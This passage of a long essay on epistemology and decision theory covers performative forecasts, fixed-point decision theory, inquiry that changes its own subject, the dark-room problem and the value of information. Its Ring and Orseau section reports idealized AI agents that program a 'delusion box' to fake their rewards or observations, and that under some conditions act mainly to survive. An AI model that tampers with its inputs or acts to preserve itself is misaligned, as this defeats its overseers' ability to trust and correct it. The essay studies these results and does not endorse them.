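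*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only a limited influence on the event, one can design a proper scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to self-consistency as one likes. The paper also proves that no rule can do this in general when there are more than two possible outcomes.

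The remedy works because every proper rule for a yes-or-no question has a curve G(x), the score (here, higher is better) that an honest forecaster expects when the event has chance x. At her best forecast, the gap between what she says and the resulting chance has size

|f′(x)G′(x)/G″(x)|,

where f′ is how fast the chance responds to her forecast, G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ is how sharply it bends. A curve that bends sharply compared with its slope leaves little room for distortion. With G(x) = e^(100x), the forecaster in the table would do best to say 21%, and the bank's chance of failing would be 20.5%.

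Such a rule doesn't stop her from starting a run in the earlier example. An honest forecaster's expected score is G(x), which under this rule is higher for likelier events. She would choose the 99% forecast if asked for the chance that the bank will fail, but the calm forecast, 90%, if asked for the chance that it will survive. The wording of the question would therefore determine whether the bank has a run. Sealing the forecast until the month was over would remove its influence, but then depositors couldn't use it.

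### Choosing the best self-consistent belief

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, makes this choice explicit. It represents an agent's view of the world as a function like f, from the credences the agent might adopt to the probabilities the agent thinks would result. To keep its beliefs accurate, the agent may adopt only self-consistent credences. If there are several, it chooses the ones with the highest expected utility.

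Under FixDT, Bob should be certain that he will cross, and a forecaster who cares about depositors should say 10%. Emily has to believe what she sees, because her honest credences are her only self-consistent ones. Friedrich should stay at 0.4, but only because certainty would ruin his day. FixDT would recommend a groundless belief if it were pleasant and made itself true. Carr discusses an example by Selim Berker in which 80% of people with an illness don't recover, but a patient would recover if she believed that she would. Many people would be glad if she believed it, but few would say that her evidence required her to.

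The theory also needs at least one self-consistent credence to exist. Alice's harsher boss leaves her with none, because his response jumps at 0.5. FixDT avoids this by requiring the agent's function to be continuous, so that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. Alice would have to treat the jump as a very steep slope, and would settle on a credence near 0.5. Her credence would then be consistent with her beliefs about how her boss responds, though those beliefs would be slightly wrong.

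Some supporters hoped that FixDT could replace the ordinary idea of an action. An engineer could wire a robot's motor to start whenever the robot is confident enough that it will start. The robot could then run the motor by believing that it will run. It wouldn't need a separate list of things it can do. It would only need to know which of its beliefs make themselves true, but it has to learn this from experience and may be unable to.

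One obstacle is that some fixed points are hard to stay at. When the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.5x, where x is the forecast, a forecaster who starts at 40% sees banks like this one fail 30% of the time. If she moves to 30%, she sees 25%, and further corrections bring her closer to 20%. But if the public reacted so strongly that each extra point in the forecast added two points to the chance of failure, the same kind of correction would take her further from the fixed point. The best fixed point for depositors might be unstable in this way. A forecaster could lower her published figures to hold the public near it, but her readers might notice and adjust them back up.

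The other obstacle remains even without such drift. Suppose Bob is practising over a shallow ditch, so he can fall and try again, and he wrongly thinks his chance of clearing it is 0.2 however confident he feels. His credence is therefore 0.2, and he clears the ditch one time in five. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and nothing in his record conflicts with his view. He would have to become confident to find out that confidence would get him across, and his current beliefs imply that becoming confident would be a mistake.

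## May an agent change the world to make it easier to predict?

Bob makes his prediction come true by believing it. More often, people make predictions come true by acting, as when someone who wants to be right about tonight's dinner cooks it herself. An agent can also simplify part of the world so that there is less to get wrong. An agent that wants only accurate beliefs from inquiry seems to have a reason to do both.

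### The biologist's fire

Carr thinks this result discredits the idea that inquiry aims only at accuracy. In her main example, which appears in both the draft *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* and the published paper, a biologist finds a small, isolated ecosystem with species found nowhere else. Its future is very hard to predict, because some populations may crowd out others, run short of food or catch new diseases. The biologist can watch it and remain uncertain about most of what will happen, or she can burn it so thoroughly that it will always be ash and be right about nearly everything in its future.

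Suppose she must predict whether each of ten species will be alive in five years. If watching for a season would give her a calibrated credence of 0.8 or 0.2 for each species, her expected Brier penalty is 0.16 per species, or 1.6 in total. If she instead burns the ecosystem and gives every species a credence of 0, her penalty is 0.

The argument runs as follows.

1. One act is better inquiry than another if the inquirer can expect it to leave her with more accurate beliefs, and good inquiry requires the best act available.
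2. The biologist can expect more accurate beliefs from burning the ecosystem than from watching it.
3. So good inquiry requires her to burn it.
4. But good inquiry doesn't require that.

The first two steps entail the third, which contradicts the fourth, so Carr rejects the first. Saying that inquiry aims at knowledge instead of accuracy doesn't help, because the biologist would also know more about the ecosystem's future if she burned it.

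One of several objections to the second step is that ash is disordered, so a full description of it would take more information than a description of the living ecosystem, and the biologist would not know most of that information. In reply, the draft changes the example so that she turns the ecosystem into pure diamond, whose atoms form a regular and stable pattern, and buries it in lead-lined concrete.

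Another objection is that she would lose the chance to learn how the ecosystem would have developed if left alone. Carr answers that the ecosystem could be so complex, and could outlive her by so long, that she would learn little of this by watching. A further objection is that the ecosystem could reveal general laws of biology, which would improve her beliefs about many other things. Carr then supposes that there are many such ecosystems, so that the others would almost certainly reveal the same laws.

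Adjusting the example like this is fair, because the first step is meant to hold in every case and a single exception refutes it. But the comparison still depends on which propositions count. There may be infinitely many that the biologist could learn only by watching, and infinitely many that she could learn only by burning. Watching wins on some finite lists and burning wins on others. To save the first step, its defenders would have to rule out every list on which burning wins. The draft argues that accuracy alone gives them no grounds for this, since the excluded propositions would be true or false like any others.

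The fourth step need not rest on sympathy for the ecosystem or a dislike of destroying something unusual, because Carr's other examples don't involve destroying anything valuable. And although burning the ecosystem may not seem so bad if there are many others like it, Carr points out that the accuracy view requires the biologist to burn it, which is much harder to accept than merely allowing her to.

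### Changing the answer to a question

In one of these, an urn holds white and blue balls in unknown proportions. You can watch some random draws or pour in blue dye until every ball is blue. Suppose you think the urn is equally likely to be one-quarter or three-quarters blue, and you want to know whether most of the balls are blue. Your expected Brier penalty is 0.25 at the start, about 0.19 after one draw, and zero if you use the dye.

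In another example, you want to know where a flock of birds with complicated migration habits will be next January. You could study sightings and webcams, or you could build a sanctuary so comfortable that the birds are sure to move in. The draft also describes trapping the birds and keeping them in your basement.

Both the dye and the sanctuary are interventions into the question, because they change the objective chances of its answers. Carr measures this change against what would have happened by default. She specifies objective chances because every successful observation changes the inquirer's credences. An act is an observation regarding a question if it might change the inquirer's credences in the answers but does not change their chances. If you lure the birds with six kinds of seed, you intervene into the question of where they will spend January, but you may also observe which seed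 they like best.

Some interventions are hard to notice. If you ask your partner "Would you like dumplings for dinner?", they may infer that you want dumplings, and come to want them too because they like to please you. "What would you like for dinner?" is less likely to have this effect, but also less likely to give you a reliable prediction. Other interventions are hard to avoid. If you want to know whether the person lying silently beside you is asleep, almost anything you do to find out makes it more likely that they are awake. So the draft claims only that an intervention into the question counts against an act as inquiry, at least in many cases, and that other considerations can outweigh it.

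### Why experiments are different

Experimenters change things on purpose. The biologist might release a beetle into the ecosystem to see whether it kills a certain moss. This affects the moss's chances of survival, so it may look as objectionable as the fire.

The difference is in what she can learn. A dependency hypothesis is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action. Decision theorists, following David Lewis, use sets of these claims, with one claim for each available action. With two actions and two possible fates for the moss, there are four possible sets.

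| If she releases the beetle | If she does not | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The moss dies | The moss lives | The beetle kills it |
| The moss dies | The moss dies | It is doomed anyway |
| The moss lives | The moss lives | It is safe either way |
| The moss lives | The moss dies | The beetle saves it |

Releasing the beetle changes what happens to the moss, but not which row is true. If the moss then dies, she can rule out the bottom two rows. To tell the top two apart, she would need a similar patch of moss without beetles.

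She learns nothing of this kind from the fire. She already knew that nothing would survive it, and lighting it prevents her from finding out how the ecosystem would have developed without it. In the same way, someone who dyes the balls in the urn already knew what colour they would become, and loses the chance to learn their original colours.

### What is wrong with intervening?

The draft considers two explanations of why interventions into a question are bad inquiry. One is that you cannot inquire into a question while deciding what its answer will be. While you wonder where the birds will go, you are guided by evidence, like any onlooker, but once you start to consider luring them, you are guided by what you want and have stopped inquiring.

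This explanation needs an account of which activities count as inquiring. People often inquire indirectly, while thinking about something else, and it isn't obvious why luring the birds couldn't be a way of inquiring. Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to draw a ball or dye them all. The toss is already an intervention, because it changes the chance that the next ball will be blue, but half the time it leads to an ordinary observation. People can also change an answer by accident while still inquiring. And if the only fault in burning the ecosystem were that it interrupts inquiry, it would be no worse than taking a break to play video games. A defender could reply that the fire also prevents future inquiry, but then the harm comes from what the biologist can no longer learn, which is closer to the other explanation.

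On that explanation, accuracy has value for inquiry only when it concerns facts that the agent's available actions can't influence. These include dependency hypotheses and facts about the past. Carr calls this view zetetic observationalism, after the Greek word for inquiring. It explains why the beetle is a good experiment and the fire is a bad one, but Carr neither accepts nor rejects it, because it has two awkward consequences.

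The first is that learning the answer to your own question is often worthless as inquiry. If the biologist wonders how many species will be alive in five years, learning how the number depends on what she does counts as inquiry, but learning the number itself doesn't, since she could have changed it. Carr thinks this may be tolerable, because several facts about how the number depends on her actions can together amount to the answer.

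The second is that the view can't be extended from inquiry to belief, because extending it would undo the accuracy-first argument that credences should fit together. If accuracy about things you can influence didn't matter, the biologist could be 90% sure that she will burn the ecosystem and 90% sure that she won't, and neither credence would be wrong to hold alongside the other. Inquiry and belief would therefore need separate theories, which is disappointing if you hoped for a single one but is no reason to think the account of inquiry is false.

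Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, doubts that inquiry has its own special norms and argues that its norms are most plausibly practical. If so, whether the biologist makes a mistake depends on her purposes. She presumably wants to understand how the ecosystem works, and the fire would prevent that. A farmer who burns an infested field to be sure that no pests are left has not made a mistake.

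### The dark room

Some theories of the brain make good prediction the aim of everything an organism does. According to predictive processing, the mind's basic task is to minimize the error in its predictions of what it will sense. According to the most ambitious version, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things survive by avoiding surprise. Surprise here is the log score of the agent's prediction, so it is greatest when the agent senses something that its model of the world made very improbable. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that the agent can calculate. An agent can reduce free energy by changing its model, or by acting so that it senses what the model predicts.

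One objection is that an agent that tries to make the world easier to predict should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be hard to predict. People and other animals don't usually do this.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a debate between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection confuses the variety in what an agent senses, H(s), with the agent's average surprise given its model m, H(s | m). In a dark room, the first is very low but the second can be high. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among four daylight scenes.

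| Where the animal stays | Variety in what it senses | Average surprise given its model |
|---|---|---|
| In the dark room | 0 | 4.61 |
| Outside, seeing each scene equally often | 1.39 | 1.40 |

This animal minimizes its surprise by leaving. An animal whose model gave darkness a probability of 0.97 would have an average surprise of only 0.03 in the room, and would stay. Friston points out that such animals exist, since some species have evolved to live in caves.

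Thornton, the information theorist, worries that the reply can accommodate any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, each of which minimizes surprise under a different model. All four detect a pink patch in the corner of the picture. The first tries to sharpen the edge of the patch and crashes into a barrier. The second finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, because its model favours chequered patterns. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, will select the model with the lowest average free energy over time. Clark, the philosopher, objects that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period to average over, and he doesn't see how the principle could supply either.

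Sun and Firestone (2020) strengthen the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* by arguing that hunger would not drive an agent out of the room, because it is easy to predict that hunger will get steadily worse until the agent dies. Sun and Firestone also doubt that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay. This explanation may well be false if it means that people really make such predictions, and it is trivially true and explains nothing if it means only that people must have predicted whatever they do. They compare it with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized on the same grounds.

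It is also unclear why a failed prediction should lead to action. In these theories, a thirsty person's desire for water is a prediction that she is drinking. When she notices that she isn't, she could make the prediction true by drinking, but it is often easier to stop predicting it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that predictions differ in precision, roughly the weight they carry against contrary evidence. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, so the agent acts on them instead of revising them. Others acquire it through habit or by learning from other people, which is how a hunger striker can override the prediction that she will eat.

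*Controlled Optimism* calls the predictions that drive action optimistic because they are predictions of good things, such as a full stomach. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which also defends the free-energy approach, objects that an agent suited to dark rooms would seek them out in the same "optimistic" way. The label therefore doesn't explain why one agent leaves a dark room and another stays; only the model and its precisions do. Friston's reply shows that an agent can minimize surprise without hiding in the dark, but it predicts behaviour only if researchers can find out what an animal expects, and how firmly, without first watching what it does in the room.

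### Adding a reward for information

An agent might leave a dark room and still never explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats leaving the room and exploring as separate problems, and Friston's distinction between the two quantities solves only the first. An early paper on the theory, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, acknowledged that an agent that samples the world to match its expectations might seem unable to explore, and suggested that it could search at random.

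Active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, now has a more systematic answer. The agent judges each plan by its expected free energy, which in one common form is

expected surprise, relative to what the agent prefers to sense
− expected information gain.

The second term measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. A plan that would teach the agent something gets a lower, and therefore better, total. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that the term follows from the mathematics once agents minimize free energy over long periods. An agent that leaves the room may make more errors at first, but what it learns helps it make fewer later.

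Suppose an agent slightly prefers its quiet room, where its expected surprise is 1.0 and there is nothing left to learn. Behind the door is either a garden or a street, which it thinks equally likely. Going out has an expected surprise of 1.4 in either case, but one look would tell the agent which it is, for an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. Subtracting that gain leaves 0.71, which is lower than 1.0, so the agent goes out. After it has looked, there is nothing more to learn outside, so going out scores 1.4 again and the agent returns to its room. Because curiosity about a fixed fact ends once the agent knows it, the theory predicts that the agent will stay outside only if there is a steady supply of new things to learn or it prefers being there.

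Sun and Firestone argue that curiosity can't account for everything people do outside dark rooms, such as riding rollercoasters, giving to charity and reading poetry. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for building models that can be tested, for example on where people move their eyes. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means giving up the claim that the principle alone is enough to predict what an agent will do.

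The information term would also give the biologist a reason to spare the ecosystem, because she can expect to learn from watching it and already knows what a fire would do. But if she preferred an unchanging view strongly enough, the first term would outweigh that reason and she would light the fire.

### An agent that can fake its own observations

An agent that cares only about predicting its own inputs can change those inputs, which is easier than changing an ecosystem as the biologist does. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between an agent's senses and the rest of the world. The box at first passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

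They offer the box to four idealized agents based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. No real computer could run these agents, but they show what each goal would lead to if the agent's reasoning had no limits.

| Agent | What it tries to maximize | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal among its observations | Programs a constant maximum reward |
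| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal, judged by its observations | Programs the observations that would show success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of its inputs it predicts correctly | Programs an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The possible environments it can rule out | Avoids relying on it |

The reward-seeker needn't be certain that the box exists. If it could expect an average reward of r (out of a maximum of 1) without the box, it will start using the box once its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. The goal-seeker may need far less credence. Its reward halves with every step of delay, so if it could fake success in 3 steps but would need 10 to actually succeed, a credence above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128, is enough.

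The prediction-seeker uses the box because the real world is complicated and hard to predict without errors. Unlike the biologist, who would at least have true beliefs about the ash, it ends up knowing only what it has told the box to show it. The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, starts with a probability for every possible environment and tries to rule out environments with as much total probability as it can. A sequence it programmed itself can't help it distinguish one world containing a box from another, so it needs observations from outside the box.

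Ring and Orseau call most of these results arguments rather than proofs. For the knowledge-seeker, they argue only that an ideal version, which already knows the true environment when it plans, won't use the box all the time. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They then let the environment rewrite the agents' programs, so that an agent can in effect die. Under some conditions the reward-seeker's best strategy is now just to survive, since the box will supply maximum reward as long as the agent's program stays intact. The prediction-seeker is in a harder position because it has to look at the outside world to avoid threats, but it makes errors when it looks and can't see that world while it uses the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its program, but survival isn't enough to get it the knowledge it wants.

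Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that stays interested in the world. But its goal doesn't include keeping the world as it is. The agent would burn the biologist's ecosystem if it expected to learn more from the fire than from any other action, though it would have no reason to if it could already predict the result.

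## How much is it worth to find something out before deciding?

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out possible worlds whether or not that helps it do anything else. Most agents also learn in order to choose better. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it decides. To calculate it, the agent averages the best expected utility it could get after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, and subtracts the best expected utility it could get by choosing straight away. This calculation leaves out any value a truth may have apart from decisions.

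### The forager's decision

The forager has 20 meals left. The table gives her total under three plans, for each kind of mushroom. She can follow the bottom plan only if someone identifies the mushroom for her before she eats.

| Plan | Nourishing (0.2) | Useless (0.5) | Deadly (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat the familiar food | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Eat one mushroom, then the better food | 40 | 19 | 0 | 17.5 |
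| Get a free, reliable identification, then eat the better food | 40 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

Knowing the mushroom's kind is worth 24 − 20 = 4 units to her, so she should give up to 4 units for an identification. No other information about its kind can be worth more.

Tasting would give her the same information, but she would have a 0.5 chance of wasting a meal worth 1, an expected loss of 0.5, and a 0.3 chance of losing all 20 meals, an expected loss of 6. The total expected loss of 6.5 exceeds the answer's value of 4 by 2.5, so she should leave the mushroom alone.

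If the mushroom were less likely to be deadly, tasting could pay. Keep the chance that it is nourishing at 0.2 and let d be the chance that it is deadly, so that the chance that it is useless is 0.8 − d. Tasting beats the familiar food only if

(0.2 × 40) + (0.8 − d) × 19 > 20,

which means that d must be below 3.2/19, or about 17%. To use this threshold, the forager needs a good estimate of the danger.

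The more meals she has ahead of her, the longer she could use what she learns from tasting the mushroom, but the more she would lose by dying. With n meals left and her original credences, she expects 0.9n − 0.5 from tasting and n from the familiar food, so tasting is worse however large n is. If d were 0.1, she would expect 1.1n − 0.7 from tasting, which would be better whenever she had more than seven meals left. If d is 0.2 or higher, tasting is worse for any number of meals.

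Now suppose that even the nourishing kind would yield only 0.8 units a meal. The forager is as uncertain as before, but learning the truth is worth nothing to her decision, since she would eat the familiar food either way. She would still lose about 6.5 units by tasting.

Incomplete evidence can be worth something if it might change what she does. Suppose the deer from the earlier example eats the mushroom. If it stays healthy, which has a probability of 0.8, her updated credences give tasting an expected total of (0.25 × 40) + (0.625 × 19) + (0.125 × 0), or about 21.9, so she should taste it. If the deer falls ill, she knows the mushroom is deadly and keeps to her 20 familiar meals. Averaged over both results, her expected total is 21.5, so watching the deer is worth 1.5 units.

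That figure is only an average. There is a one in ten chance that the mushroom is deadly and the deer stays healthy. In that case the forager reasonably concludes that the mushroom is safe enough to eat, and she dies, although she would have lived if she had never seen the deer.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good wanted to solve a problem raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows, including that fact. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should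 prefer the second. Good answered that she expects to win more by using it.

For the proof, let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of an act a given a piece of evidence e. An agent that decides now must pick a single act for every result the evidence might have, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ],

where the sum runs over the possible results. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects

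Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

The second agent can always pick the same act as the first, so it does at least as well after each result, and therefore on average. The two averages are equal only if a single act is best, or ties for best, after every possible result. In the forager's table, deciding now means choosing either the familiar food or the tasting plan for all three columns, while a free identification lets her take the larger entry in each column, which gives 40, 20 and 20.

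Torsell traces earlier versions of Good's result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, and a largely overlooked 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson asked why people feel more satisfied with a probability when it takes more details into account, and answered by comparing the gains that a better-informed and a worse-informed gambler could expect from the same series of bets.

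Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem still holds when an experience shifts an agent's credences without making anything certain, or when she only thinks a problem over, as long as she trusts the change in advance. If the forager learned now only that her credence in "deadly" was about to become 0.1, she would have to be willing to adopt 0.1 immediately.

### Comparing experiments

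Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. In 1951 David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares two experiments, each described by the probability of each result in each possible state of the world. Experiment A is at least as valuable as experiment B to every agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever it has to decide, exactly when someone could imitate B by adding noise to A's results. For example, someone who could identify the mushroom could imitate the deer. She would report "healthy" if the mushroom was nourishing or useless. If it was deadly, she would report "ill" with probability two-thirds and "healthy" otherwise. So nobody should prefer evidence from the deer to a free identification.

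Most pairs of experiments can't be put in order this way. Suppose one test shows only whether a mushroom is nourishing, and another only whether it is deadly. The test for nourishment is worth 4 to the forager. The test for poison is worth 3.5, because if the mushroom passes, she must still risk a wasted meal to find out whether it is nourishing. But a parent deciding whether to dig up the mushrooms beside her house needs only the test for poison. Nor can the values of the two tests simply be added together. Both tests together are worth 4 to the forager, not 7.5, because she can already decide what to eat from the test for nourishment.

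Blackwell's order compares experiments only by what they reveal. Tasting the mushroom and having it identified reveal the same thing, so it ranks them equally, although the forager would lose 6.5 units by choosing the wrong experiment.

### Costs and side effects

Good assumes in his proof that the agent has the same acts available, with the same payoffs, before and after it gets the evidence. If a test takes time or money, the agent has to subtract that from the value of the evidence, as the forager did.

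Finding something out can make one of the options worse, which is easy to overlook. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she likes suspense. If she first read a summary that names the villain, she would prefer the biography, but she would enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel, so she does better to choose without the summary. Schwarz adapted the case from one discussed in Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), which argues that such evidence isn't free in Good's sense, because knowing the villain makes the novel less enjoyable. This answer saves the theorem, but it also means that an agent can't tell whether evidence is free just by checking that nobody charges for it.

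Schwarz thinks the example exposes a deeper gap in the proof. The proof treats learning as updating on one of several exclusive answers to a question, such as "the butler did it" or "the cook did it". But the reader learns both who the villain is and that she now knows it, and none of the answers includes that second fact. In realistic cases, people always learn something like this about their own knowledge. The omission is harmless for most decisions, because their payoffs don't depend on what the agent knows.

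Gathering evidence can also use up the thing the agent wanted to know about. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film where Costello has to keep a match dry. When it's time to use it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry. Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. His belief about the match was accurate, but it was worth having only while he could still use the match, and the test used it up.

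Good's theorem was never meant for tests like Costello's, after which he can no longer do what he could do before. That excludes many of the tests available to an agent that can learn only by acting. When a test has lasting effects, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is worth doing. For each such test, the agent has to weigh the value of the answer against what it would lose through those effects.

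### When others respond to what you know

Someone may be able to buy health insurance at the average price as long as neither she nor the insurer knows whether she will develop a certain disease. If she takes a free genetic test, and the insurer finds out and asks for the result, she may no longer be able to get that price. Game theorists commonly say that information can harm a person in this way when other people respond to it, but can't harm someone who decides alone.

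Schwarz gives an example in which nobody responds after you look, but someone has predicted whether you will. You must choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she predicted that you would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that you would not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

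If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average by your present credences. If you look, you will become confident that she predicted it, and you will take the black box, which is worth $0.50 by the same credences. So you should refuse to look at the weather, even though looking is free.

This calculation uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Looking can't change what is already in the boxes, so you keep your even odds while you decide whether to look. A rival view, evidential decision theory, judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails for this view too. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Suppose she offers to let you look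 inside the opaque box first, and she predicts just as well for people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist would decline, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Skyrms argued that we can save the theorem by adopting a causal theory and treating the possible states of the world as dependency hypotheses, like those about the beetle and the moss. Schwarz's example of the boxes counts against this. In his own attempt at a proof, Schwarz has to add the condition that the agent's decision to look does not affect the probabilities of what it would learn.

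In another of his cases, even that condition isn't enough. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no reason to favour either, and has put $1 in it. If you choose now, you will get the dollar. A friend who saw her do it offers you a note that names the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read it, you will follow it and expect $0.90, so you shouldn't read it. Good's formula goes wrong here because it calculates the value of choosing now from your credence that the dollar is in each box. If you think the two boxes are equally likely to hold it, that value is $0.50, although you know that you will get $1 whichever box you take.

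### When the agent may misuse the evidence

Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will respond properly to whatever it learns. One of Skyrms's counterexamples is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary people should also doubt themselves, because psychologists have documented many ways people misjudge evidence.

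In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased in either direction. If she sees the first toss, she should assign a probability of 2/3 to the second landing the same way. She can decline to bet, make a small bet in which she wins or loses $1, or make a large bet in which she wins $2 or loses $10. Without seeing the first toss, her best expected gain is zero. If she sees it and updates correctly, she will make the small bet and expect to gain a third of a dollar.

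But she might overreact. If she became more than 90% sure that the coin would land the same way again, she would make the large bet, on which she now expects to lose $2. (Neth makes her exactly 90% sure, but at that point the two bets look equally good to her.) If ε is the chance that she will overreact, seeing the first toss is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7. Ann may in fact update perfectly every time. She should still refuse to look if she thinks there is a large enough chance that she won't. She fails Skyrms's test of trusting the change in advance, because if she learned now that she was about to become 95% sure of a second head, she would still give it only 2/3.

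Neth uses this to explain why people may reasonably refuse some medical tests, mark essays without seeing the students' names, or avoid checking their investments every day. Neth also proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that an agent with any doubt about how it will update its beliefs should refuse free information before at least one possible decision. But a small doubt may rarely matter. If Ann thought she had a one in twenty chance of overreacting, she would still expect to gain about 22 cents by watching the first toss.

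Defenders of free evidence can answer that the problem is what Ann does with the evidence. If she could commit beforehand to making the small bet on whichever side came up, she would gain by looking. More generally, an agent that is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand can't expect to lose by getting free evidence, because one of its plans is to ignore the evidence. Neth replies that people are often unsure of their future rationality and can't do anything about it. Whether Ann should look therefore depends partly on whether she can bind herself, for example by handing her instructions to someone else.

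### Imprecise credences

Good's agent has an exact credence in every relevant proposition. Many philosophers think evidence is often too limited to justify this, and represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Bradley and Steele show that free evidence can look harmful to such an agent.

Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is 0.5, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

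Suppose you can find out, before you bet, which urn the coin toss selected. That urn might hold any number of black marbles from none to ten, so your probability for black widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The bet's expected value could then be anything from −1 to 3. If your rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expectation, you will turn the bet down and get nothing. Since you can foresee this, you would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

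One response is to conclude that rational agents must have exact credences. Bradley and Steele instead attribute the problem to the worst-case rule. They prefer a rule that lets you choose any option unless some other option is better according to every probability function in your set. They prove that this rule always permits you to accept free evidence before deciding.

The rule also permits you to pay to avoid the evidence, which Good's theorem rules out for an agent with exact credences. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. A critic could take this as a reason to prefer exact credences. The example doesn't settle which side is right, but it shows that an agent can't have both imprecise credences and a strict duty to accept free evidence.

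### The value of keeping a choice open

Sometimes the agent can get information just by waiting. In that case an act that can't be undone has an extra drawback, because the agent won't be able to use the information when it comes. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this point in 1974 about irreversible investments.

Suppose a landowner can build on a wild valley, and building can't be undone. Built land is worth 10 this period and 10 the next. If the valley is left wild, it is worth 8 this period. Next period it will be worth either 18 or 0, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows there has a medical use. Scientists will find out before the next period starts.

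| Plan | This period | Next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide without the scientists' result | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, then decide with the scientists' result | 8 | 14 | 22 |

An owner who replaced the uncertain value with its average, 9, would build at once, because 10 is more than either 8 or 9. But waiting for the result lets her keep the valley wild if the plant is useful and build if it isn't, so she expects (0.5 × 18) + (0.5 × 10) = 14 in the next period. She should wait, even if she doesn't dislike risk.

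Economists call the difference between 22 and 18, which is 4, the quasi-option value of waiting. It is the value of the scientists' information to an owner who has kept the valley wild. The same information is worth nothing to her if she has already built. If the scientists were not going to find anything out, waiting would be worth only 18, and she should build now.

The same consideration affects how much danger the forager should accept. Suppose someone who can identify the mushroom for free will arrive after her next five meals. If she eats the familiar food until then, she expects 5 units from those meals and (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 15) = 18 from the other fifteen, for a total of 23. Without a visitor, tasting only had to beat 20, and it did so if the chance of death was below about 17%. Now it has to beat 23, so

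(0.2 × 40) + (0.8 − d) × 19 > 23,

and the chance of death has to be below about 1%.

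## Which truths are worth learning when no decision is in view?

By the forager's calculation, learning a fact is worth nothing unless it might change what she does. Yet she may wonder why the moon changes shape, even though none of her choices depends on the answer. *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm, 2008) quotes Alvin Goldman's example of the dinosaurs' extinction, which fascinates people even though knowing its cause would make no material difference to their lives.

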